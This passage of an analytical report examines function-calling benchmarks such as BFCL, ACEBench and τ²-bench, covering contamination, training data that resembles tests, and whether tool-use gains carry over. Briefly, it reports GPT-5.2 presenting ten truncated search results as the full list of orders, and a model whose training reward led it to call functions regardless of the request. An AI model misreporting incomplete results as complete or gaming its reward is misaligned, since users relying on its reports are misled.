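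Each of the three models was also tested on the other two models' training data, with a language model judging the answers. On APIGen's data, the model trained on the varied set scored 73.2% and the ToolACE model 69.0%. On ToolACE's data, the varied-set model scored 67.0% and the APIGen model 63.2%. On the varied set, the ToolACE and APIGen models scored only 46.8% and 48.8%. Synthetic datasets built to teach function calling evidently differ a good deal, and a model that scores 77% on BFCL's curated requests can fail on more than half of a more varied set.

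These results cover single-turn requests in English and one small model. The full public versions of ToolACE and APIGen are more than ten times the size of the samples used here, and the ranking could change at that scale.

### Does resemblance inflate a score?

A sceptic would say that when a model is trained on examples that resemble the test, its score reflects how well its developers prepared it for the test. The developers can answer that training is meant to teach useful skills, and that users want a model to fill in arguments correctly, tell similar functions apart and ask for missing details such as a city.

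The developers seem to be right about skills. GenesisFunc's practice at spotting invalid values is no reason to discount its ACEBench score, just as hours in a simulator are no reason to discount a pilot's test result. A score does deserve discounting when the training and the test share something that the model's future work won't, such as the deletion rule in BFCL's file system, the wording of a prompt or, most clearly, a set of reference answers.

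Shared tools fall in between, and how to treat them depends on how the model will be used. A company that wants an agent for its own fixed set of functions can generate training data about exactly those functions, so the relevant figure is GenesisFunc's 81.9% on ACEBench, which includes the benefit of training on the tools. The 78.6% is the relevant figure for someone who plans to connect the model to tools it has never seen.

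The choice of skills a benchmark tests is a bigger source of error than its use of familiar tools. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) compares two 8-billion-parameter models that score 77.6% and 78.6% on BFCL V3 and tie on its base conversations, yet finish 47.5 points apart on τ²-bench, which uses a live simulated user. Progress during training is also a poor guide to evaluation results. In *LegoEnv*'s reinforcement learning run, the reward on the training tasks kept rising after the evaluation pass rate had levelled off at around 40%, barely above where it started.

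Concern about training data that resembles the test is strongest for the multi-turn splits, where researchers have trained models on the test's own conversations. It is weakest for single-turn calls, where changing the tools moves scores by only a few points. Outsiders can't tell how much this concern applies to the leading commercial models on either kind of test.

### What BFCL does about contamination

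BFCL's main defence is its Live data. New tasks help at first because no model can have trained on them. That protection weakens once the tasks are public, and any model trained since August 2024 could have seen the Live tasks.

It is hard to detect memorisation by comparing a model's scores on the older curated (Non-Live) tasks and the Live tasks. Live requests are messier, so a gap is normal even without memorisation, and a model that had practised with functions from both sets would show a smaller gap. In Xu, Deng and colleagues' results, the Live score is 13.3 points below the Non-Live score for GPT-4o, 10.8 points below for Qwen3-8B, and 9.5 points below for GenesisFunc's model, which was trained on BFCL's own functions.

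The team doesn't appear to have delivered the contamination metrics on its roadmap. G-REPA's copy of the roadmap gives completion dates for finished items, but not for the metrics or a new batch of Live tasks. The missing date is weak evidence, because the "agentic function-calling leaderboard" has no date either, although the same page announces its release in July 2025. The list of releases on Gorilla's package page is stronger evidence. It runs from V1 to the three parts of V4, and none of those releases deals with contamination.

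A public metric for contamination would be difficult to build because nobody outside a company can search its training data for test items. The metric would have to rely on the model's behaviour, usually by rewording the test items and seeing whether the score falls. That check would be unreliable on BFCL, because its matcher probably caused most of the drop that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found after rewording. A fresh batch of Live tasks would work better. If a model did much worse on new tasks than on old ones from the same kinds of contributors, contamination would be the likely explanation.

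## Tests unlike the training data: whether gains carry over

New Live tasks would show whether a model had memorised the old ones, but they would still be single requests of a familiar kind. Researchers use out-of-distribution tests, which differ from the training data, to find out whether training has taught the model something broader. The value of a good result depends on what differs and by how much.

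### What can differ

| What changes | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A function that looks up the weather | A function that looks up share prices |
| Domain | Banking | Health care |
| Output format | The model's usual notation for calls | ACEBench's bracketed lists |
| Kind of interaction | A scripted user who states every detail | A simulated user who has to be asked |
| Kind of task | Placing an order | Researching a question over several searches |

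Most studies change several of these at once, which makes a low score hard to explain.

Researchers who train models on BFCL V3, or on data like it, often test them on the web search and memory tasks of V4. *RODS* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts these tasks as held out because V3 has no information retrieval or long-term memory tasks. ACEBench is also a popular held-out test because a different team wrote its functions and it requires its own notation.

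Whether a test is out-of-distribution depends on what the model was trained on. The developers of xLAM-2-8b trained it on the original τ-bench, so Fang and colleagues grey out its scores on the retail and airline tasks of the successor, τ²-bench. Those tasks are a fair held-out test for their own model, which also started from Llama-3.1-8B. xLAM-2-8b scores 57.5% on retail, where Llama-3.1-8B without further training scores 5.9%. The retail score overstates its general ability as a customer-service agent, because on the telecom tasks, which its developers had not trained it for, it scores 12.5%, below Llama's 22.5%.

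Many papers train models on BFCL V3, but it can also be a held-out test. *TIER* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B on 1,240 examples from another dataset, DepthBench, and tests it on V3.

### New tools, new notation and missing skills

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) uses ACEBench to separate the effect of new content from the effect of a new call format. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on calls in Qwen's own notation, then tests it on new tools and scenarios, with calls written either in that notation or in ACEBench's template.

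On simple single-step tasks, models trained by supervised fine-tuning could handle new tools, but their scores dropped sharply when the notation changed too. With a few other training methods, scores held fairly steady when both changed but fell when only the tools did. These results come from one very small model, so they don't establish a general rule. They do show that a poor ACEBench score can reflect unfamiliar notation more than unfamiliar tools, and notation matters much less to a company that can choose its own.

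*ToolLoop* directly tests the effect of sharing tools between the training data and the test. Its pipeline picks a function or a combination of functions, writes a user request to fit, and then writes the call. Programs and a language model check each step and send errors back for correction up to three times. Training on the resulting 11,024 single-turn examples raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 82.1% to 86.4% on BFCL's single-turn tasks. Because some of the functions came from BFCL, the paper also reports a version trained without any that overlap with the test. That version scored 86.1%, keeping about nine-tenths of the gain.

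On ACEBench, the same training gave mixed results.

| ACEBench category | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Atom | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| Similar APIs | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Single-turn | 59.5% | 66.5% |
| User profile | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| Average | 64.9% | 72.1% |

The average gives the four categories equal weight, although Atom has 300 items and the user-profile category has about 50. If every item counted equally, the gain would be nearly 11 points instead of 7. So the improvement in filling in arguments and telling functions apart is real, and the 7-point average may understate it.

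The user-profile score fell, though, and the scores of two models trained on other synthetic datasets fell further, to 54%. On 50 items, these are drops of two answers for the first model and five for each of the others. Any one of them could be chance, but all three scores fell. *ToolLoop* suggests that training on tool calls weakens personalised choices when the data doesn't include user preferences. This seems plausible because its examples teach a model to find every value in the request, while some of the values for a profile item are elsewhere.

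The way a model trains can matter as much as the data. *TIER* compares several methods that use the same 1,240 examples.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Non-Live | Live | Multi-turn | Irrelevance | V3 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 78.5% | 33.4% | 79.1% | 64.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, TIER's reward | 85.9% | 82.0% | 39.1% | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.1% | 79.5% | 19.3% | 90.3% | 61.5% |
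| Reinforcement learning, ToolRL's reward | 84.1% | 44.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 37.3% |

TIER's reward improved multi-turn performance by almost 6 points on tools the model had not trained with, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 14 points. The model trained with ToolRL's reward passed 3 of the 800 multi-turn conversations and made a call on nearly every irrelevance task, so it had apparently learned to call a function whatever the request. All four models score between 84% and 89% on the Non-Live tasks, so those scores would not have predicted these differences.

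### HardGen

Hao and colleagues built the HardGen data pipeline around the mistakes of small models. They tested Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on 2,095 tools and kept the 1,204 that both models got wrong. They then recorded the dependencies between tools and generated sequences of calls that lead up to a difficult call.

In one example, two calls look up the postal codes of the cities Rivermist and Stonebrook, and a third buys a ticket using the codes. A language model summarises the sequence as a single imaginary tool that buys a ticket from city names alone. A second model writes a matching request, such as one for a ticket between the two cities, without mentioning postal codes. A third has to fulfil the request with the real tools. If it fails, a fourth gives it a hint that doesn't reveal the answer, for up to three attempts. The training set has 27,000 examples and includes only sequences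 in which every call is correct.

Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on this data with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 when a call was in the right format and exactly matched the reference, and 0 otherwise. The trained model scored higher on BFCL V3 than much larger commercial models.

| Model | Non-Live | Live | Multi-turn | V3 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 87.9% | 76.4% | 22.1% | 62.13% |
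| Qwen3-4B with HardGen | 90.7% | 83.6% | 63.1% | 79.14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.6% | 79.8% | 68.4% | 78.92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9% | 70.4% | 28.1% | 60.12% |

The 0.2-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 comes entirely from single calls, since Claude is 5 points ahead on the multi-turn tasks. The 19-point lead over GPT-5.2 comes mostly from the multi-turn tasks. The same training without the hard requests still raised the multi-turn score to 54.4%, so ordinary practice accounts for 32 of the 41 points gained.

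V3 may also be much closer to the training data than the description "APIs from real environments" suggests. Rivermist is a city in BFCL's simulated car service, and Fang and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which the user asks for the distance from San Francisco to Rivermist. That service, like the ticket example, needs postal codes instead of city names. Another HardGen example uses a file system where `cat` and `tail` work only on files in the current folder, much like BFCL's rule for `rm`. Hao and colleagues don't say that they used BFCL's services, but at least some of their tools seem to come from those services or imitate them.

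The V4 results are therefore more interesting. Hao and colleagues treat V4 as held out and report V4 scores for a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they also trained on HardGen data. An appendix gives the same model's V3 scores.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | With HardGen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 single-turn | 77.4% | 84.6% | 7.2 |
| V3 multi-turn | 11.1% | 53.1% | 42.0 |
| V3 total | 55.3% | 74.1% | 18.8 |
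| V4 web search | 3.0% | 16.0% | 13.0 |
| V4 memory | 10.8% | 24.8% | 14.1 |

Hao and colleagues take the V4 gains as evidence that the model learned robust reasoning patterns rather than memorising templates. They are partly right. The training data contained no task like V4's, and an increase of 13 questions in 100 is too large to be luck. The trained model also beat four other tool-tuned models built from Llama-3.1-8B, the best of which, ToolACE-2-8B, scored 8.5% on search and 18.5% on memory.

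But the gains on V4 are a third the size of the multi-turn gain on V3, and the final scores are low. GPT-5.2 got 75.5% on web search and 45.8% on memory, according to leaderboard figures copied by LLM Reference. The HardGen version of Llama-3.1-8B is 14 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on V3 but about 60 points behind it on web search. A buyer who chose between the two for a research assistant based on V3 would pick the wrong model.

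The gain is also hard to interpret because the model started at 3%. A model scoring that low may be failing for a simple reason, such as giving up after one search. If multi-turn practice taught it to keep making calls until it had an answer, its score would rise a good deal without any improvement in how it chooses queries or judges sources. Hao and colleagues don't break down the failures, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from persistence. They acknowledge that nobody has fully explored how HardGen generalises to entirely new sets of tools.

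### RODS

RODS, a method from Fang and colleagues, generates new training tasks while the model is learning. It starts from the same 400 BFCL V3 conversations as Environment Tuning, and Lu, Zhuang and Lin worked on both methods. The model attempts each task 16 times, and its reward is the share of turns that pass.

Reinforcement learning works by comparing good attempts with bad ones. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the task teaches nothing. Fang and colleagues therefore look for tasks with an average reward between 0.20 and 0.85 and rank them by

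priority = 4 × r × (1 − r),

where r is the average reward. A task with r = 0.5 has priority 1, and one with r = 0.8 has priority 0.64.

For each chosen task, language models write a new one with a similar structure. In one original conversation, the user converts 166 litres of petrol to gallons, has the car started, then asks whether it can reach Rivermist from San Francisco. In the new version, the user converts 7.8 litres, checks the fuel and adds 4 gallons, then asks about a drive from Crescent Hollow to Autumnville. A program runs the new reference calls in a copy of the simulated service to check that they work. The pool of generated tasks holds at most 400, and tasks are removed when the model has mastered them or can't make progress on them.

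On the other 400 V3 conversations, RODS gave the best result for each of three models. Qwen3-4B rose from 22.1% to 56.0% with RODS, compared with 50.5% for Environment Tuning and 50.0% for training on the fixed 400 tasks. Selecting the right tasks seems to matter more than adding tasks, since Qwen3-4B reached only 51.3% when the system chose its seeds at random.

The fixed-data scores for the two other models, 36.9% and 28.3%, are the ones Lu and colleagues had published for Environment Tuning, so it isn't clear which method that row describes. In every split, the baseline for Qwen3-4B is identical to its leaderboard score on all 800 conversations, so Fang and colleagues probably didn't measure it on their 400 test conversations. Neither problem could account for a gain of more than 30 points, but the first makes the 6-point lead over fixed data less certain.

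The test conversations use the same simulated services as the training tasks and may include altered copies of those tasks. Fang and colleagues therefore ran the trained Llama-3.1-8B on three other benchmarks.

| Test | Untrained | Environment Tuning | RODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V3 multi-turn, test half | 5.5% | 28.4% | 30.9% |
| BFCL V4 web search | 2.5% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| BFCL V4 memory | 11.6% | 18.1% | 20.5% |
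| τ²-bench retail | 5.9% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| τ²-bench airline | 30.0% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 22.5% | 30.0% | 33.0% |
| ACEBench Agent, multi-turn | 3.3% | 11.3% | 14.3% |
| ACEBench Agent, multi-step | 5.0% | 6.3% | 8.0% |

Every score went up, which is encouraging for training on only 400 seed conversations. Fang and colleagues argue that the varied names, values and starting states forced the model to learn abstract patterns of multi-turn reasoning. The table gives this explanation little support, because Environment Tuning, which adds no new tasks, produced most of the same gains on V4 and ACEBench. On web search, RODS answered only one more question correctly than Environment Tuning across the two 100-question versions. The gains more likely carried over mainly because of reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks in general.

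The gains are also small in absolute terms. On ACEBench's 20 multi-step tasks, the average number completed rose from 1 to 1.6. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, where an agent must follow a shop's rules while talking to a simulated customer, the trained model still fails 92% of the time. ToolACE-2-8B, an older tool-tuned model, scored 11.0% on the ACEBench Agent tasks and 22.6% on V4 memory, so RODS raised Llama-3.1-8B to about the same level as another training method already had.

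### A simulated company

The best evidence of gains on quite different work comes from a much larger model. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop for computer parts, where the model works as a customer-support agent. The shop has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products, warranties and policies. Experts wrote the tasks and a list of checkable criteria for each, such as pointing out that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card. A language model judges the final answer against these criteria, and the reward is the share it meets.

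The tasks expose errors that single calls would not reveal. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders for a product. The search tool returned ten results, the most it can return at once, going back only to 18 November. GPT-5.2 reported these ten as the full list.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks. They then tested it on 150 held-out tasks from the same shop and on three outside benchmarks.

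| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL simple calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-bench retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |

BFCL's parallel split has 200 items, so that gain is nine more correct answers. τ²-bench's retail tasks involve customer service for a shop, so the tools are new to the model but the kind of work is familiar. Toolathlon is the hardest test here of whether gains carry over. Its 108 tasks, such as managing servers or grading coursework, span 32 applications and 604 tools and take about 20 turns each.

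Mehta and colleagues ran Toolathlon three times. The trained model passed between 25.0% and 26.9% of the tasks in each run, so its score did not come from one lucky run. It passed 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10 before training, and this added consistency may matter more to a user than the higher average. It also took 33 turns per task, up from 28, which Mehta and colleagues read as more thorough exploration.

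They credit the shop's realism and variety, a conclusion that suits Surge AI, the company that built it. The experiment didn't compare the shop with a cruder simulation, so it can't show that realism caused the gains. Training on any long tasks with a sensible reward might have worked as well. The published Toolathlon scores by task type, which range from 38% on data analysis and finance to 8% on the note-taking application Notion, cover only the trained model, so they don't show where it improved. Results are also missing for BFCL's multi-turn splits, the part of that benchmark most similar to the training.

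### Untrained models as a baseline

Claims that gains carry over also depend on what the trained model is compared with. In *CURATEEVO*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on logs of agents at work, mostly on programming tasks, and kept ACEBench's Agent tasks, BFCL V4 and τ²-bench for testing. These logs are very different from BFCL's own conversations. GPT-5.4 rewrote the program that selects and cleans the logs, based on the trained model's failures on a held-out part of them. The reported score on V4 rose from 13.8% to 52.4%.

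The 13.8%, however, belongs to a model trained by reinforcement learning on the uncleaned logs, not an untrained one. The equivalent 8-billion-parameter baseline got 18.7%. *EnvACE* (2026), a paper on training agents to predict how their tools will respond, reports 44.0% for plain Qwen3-8B on V4. The two papers seem to use the same scale, since both report about 47% for another trained model, EnvScaler-8B. Training on raw logs may therefore have badly damaged the model, or the baseline may have run under worse conditions. Either way, much of the apparent gain probably only makes up for the baseline's low score.

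*EnvACE* reports a gain of only 2 points over the plain model, from 44.0% to 46.0%. The paper presents this result, along with scores of 36.7% on τ²-bench and 16.0% on VitaBench, as evidence of tool-use ability that transfers. The gain is modest next to HardGen's fivefold increase on web search, but HardGen's Llama-3.1-8B started at about 3%, and a score that low is much easier to multiply than the 44.0% Qwen3-8B started from.

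Scores also vary between papers that use the same benchmark name. Wang and colleagues report 47.2% for RODS on "BFCL-V4", while Fang and colleagues report 18.0%. The two groups trained different base models. Fang and colleagues also average only web search and memory, while Wang and colleagues' figure probably covers all of V4, including the single calls that most models get right.

### When benchmarks rank the same models differently

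If tests of tool use measured one general ability, they would rank models in roughly the same order. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (October 2025) compiles the scores of several then-current models.

| Model | τ²-bench telecom | BFCL multi-turn base | ACEBench Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 33.5% | 32.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 65.8% | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| o3 | 58.2% | 44.0% | 63.3% |
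| o4-mini | 46.5% | 53.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 45.6% | 53.5% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.5% | 44.0% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.2% | 35.0% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 is first by 31 points on telecom support and last on the other two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro is last on telecom and second on ACEBench. The rank correlation between telecom and BFCL scores is 0.05, where 1 means the models are in the same order and around 0 means the orders are unrelated. Without GPT-5 it rises to 0.70, so GPT-5 accounts for most of that disagreement. The BFCL and ACEBench rankings disagree even without GPT-5.

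The paper suggests that some models have overfitted to familiar benchmarks. That could be true, but several duller explanations would produce the same pattern.

One difference between the tests is that BFCL's scripted user can't answer a model's questions, while τ²-bench's simulated user can. When Liu and Han told a later model, GPT-5.4, to act and not ask, its score on BFCL's base conversations rose by 23.5 points. GPT-5's low score there may therefore reflect its habit of asking questions more than its ability. The low score isn't a one-off error, since GPT-5.2 got 36.5% on the same split in the leaderboard figures.

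Format may also affect the results. According to the paper, every experiment except ACEBench used native function-calling format, and a model trained for native calls may do worse in plain text. ACEBench also has only 50 Agent tasks, so gaps of about ten points between models on those tasks mean little.

The paper also took most of these figures from an earlier study and doesn't mark which ones. For six of the seven models, the airline and retail scores on τ-bench are identical to those on τ²-bench. Two different benchmarks are unlikely to produce twelve exact matches, so one set of results probably appears twice. The paper's overall score is the average of the table's seven rows, so it would double-count them.

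GPT-5's gap of more than 60 points is too wide to be sampling error, but the table doesn't show how much of it comes from the model and how much from the test conditions. Comparing models across benchmarks requires one team to run all the benchmarks with the same software and settings.

### MAVEN

*On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* also introduces MAVEN, a test of whether models can handle unfamiliar work. It consists of 100 templates for multi-step problems in mathematics and physics, and changing the numbers in a template produces new versions. The model has tools such as an equation solver, and must use them for every calculation, make only one call per reply and check its intermediate results. GPT-4.1 judges the work. Of the 100 points for partial credit, 70 are for using the tools well, 20 for correctness and 10 for the approach.

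Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70% of the problems, Kimi K2 57%, Grok 4 55%, o4-mini 38% and GPT-5 32%. CoreThink, a layer of software around the open model gpt-oss-120b, scored highest at 71%. Without it, gpt-oss-120b scored 48%.

The company that funded the paper makes CoreThink, so the people who designed the test also had a system to sell. CoreThink's one-point lead over Claude is a single problem. The test also suits CoreThink, which splits a job into small, checkable steps and makes one call for each, close to what MAVEN's rules require. A model that does several steps of algebra without a call for each would lose points even if its answer was right.

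The paper is also unreliable about the benchmarks it wants to improve on. It criticises ACEBench for relying on language models or live API calls for scoring, but ACEBench uses programs to score answers, and Chen and colleagues gave avoiding costly language-model graders as one reason for building it. The paper also credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "true generalization" across all the benchmarks, although its cross-benchmark table doesn't include that model.

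The label "out-of-distribution" is doubtful too. MAVEN differs from BFCL and ACEBench, but to be out-of-distribution it must differ from the models' training data, which their developers haven't published. Its rules are unfamiliar, but its subjects, textbook mathematics and physics, are probably among the most familiar to any large model.

The most useful result is how much the CoreThink software layer raised scores without any change to the models. GPT-5 went from 32% to 66%, and Meta's Llama-4 Maverick from 6% to 54%. The layer can't have added 48 points of mathematical ability, so Maverick must already have been able to solve many of these problems but failed to follow the procedure. Its 6% would be a very poor estimate of what it could do in a well-built system.

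### Real gains and general ones

Good evidence supports the claim that training on tool use improves performance on tests unlike the training data. Several teams have found this improvement with different base models, training methods and held-out benchmarks, and the Toolathlon result held over repeated runs. But Xu, Li and colleagues found no gain on multi-turn tasks that their training didn't cover, and xLAM-2-8b got worse at telecom support. Papers reporting that gains didn't carry over may also be less likely to be published.

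The claim that such gains are general goes much further, and the evidence for it is weak. One way to compare gains from different starting scores is to calculate the share of a model's failures that the training removed.

| Training | Test most like the training data | Tests less like it |
|---|---|---|
| HardGen, Llama-3.1-8B | BFCL V3 multi-turn: 47% | V4 memory: 16%; V4 web search: 13% |
| RODS, Llama-3.1-8B | BFCL V3 multi-turn, test half: 27% | V4 web search: 13%; V4 memory: 10%; ACEBench Agent: 7%; τ²-bench: 7% |
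| CoreCraft, GLM 4.6 | Held-out tasks from the shop: 15% | τ²-bench retail: 24%; Toolathlon: 8% |

The two methods that trained on BFCL-like tasks lost half or more of their effect on other kinds of tasks. CoreCraft's effect on Toolathlon was also about half of its effect on its own test, but its effect on τ²-bench's shop tasks was larger than on its own test, perhaps because the τ²-bench tasks are easier. This measure is crude, since the last failures on any test tend to be the hardest to fix, and the tests differ in difficulty.

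A model that leads by 15 points on a leaderboard won't necessarily lead by about 15 points elsewhere, though readers often assume it will. If the model was trained on tasks similar to the benchmark's, a more reasonable guess is that a third to a half of its improvement will carry over, and on a new kind of task the gain may be close to nothing. People who practise one job also improve less at related ones, and a small gain on unfamiliar work may still be worth the cost of training.

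CoreCraft's better balance between familiar and unfamiliar tests might come from its realistic tasks, from the much larger model, or from a reward that doesn't depend on matching reference calls. Telling these apart would require training the same model in realistic and simplified versions of the shop, then running every held-out test on both resulting models. Mehta and colleagues list that comparison as future work.
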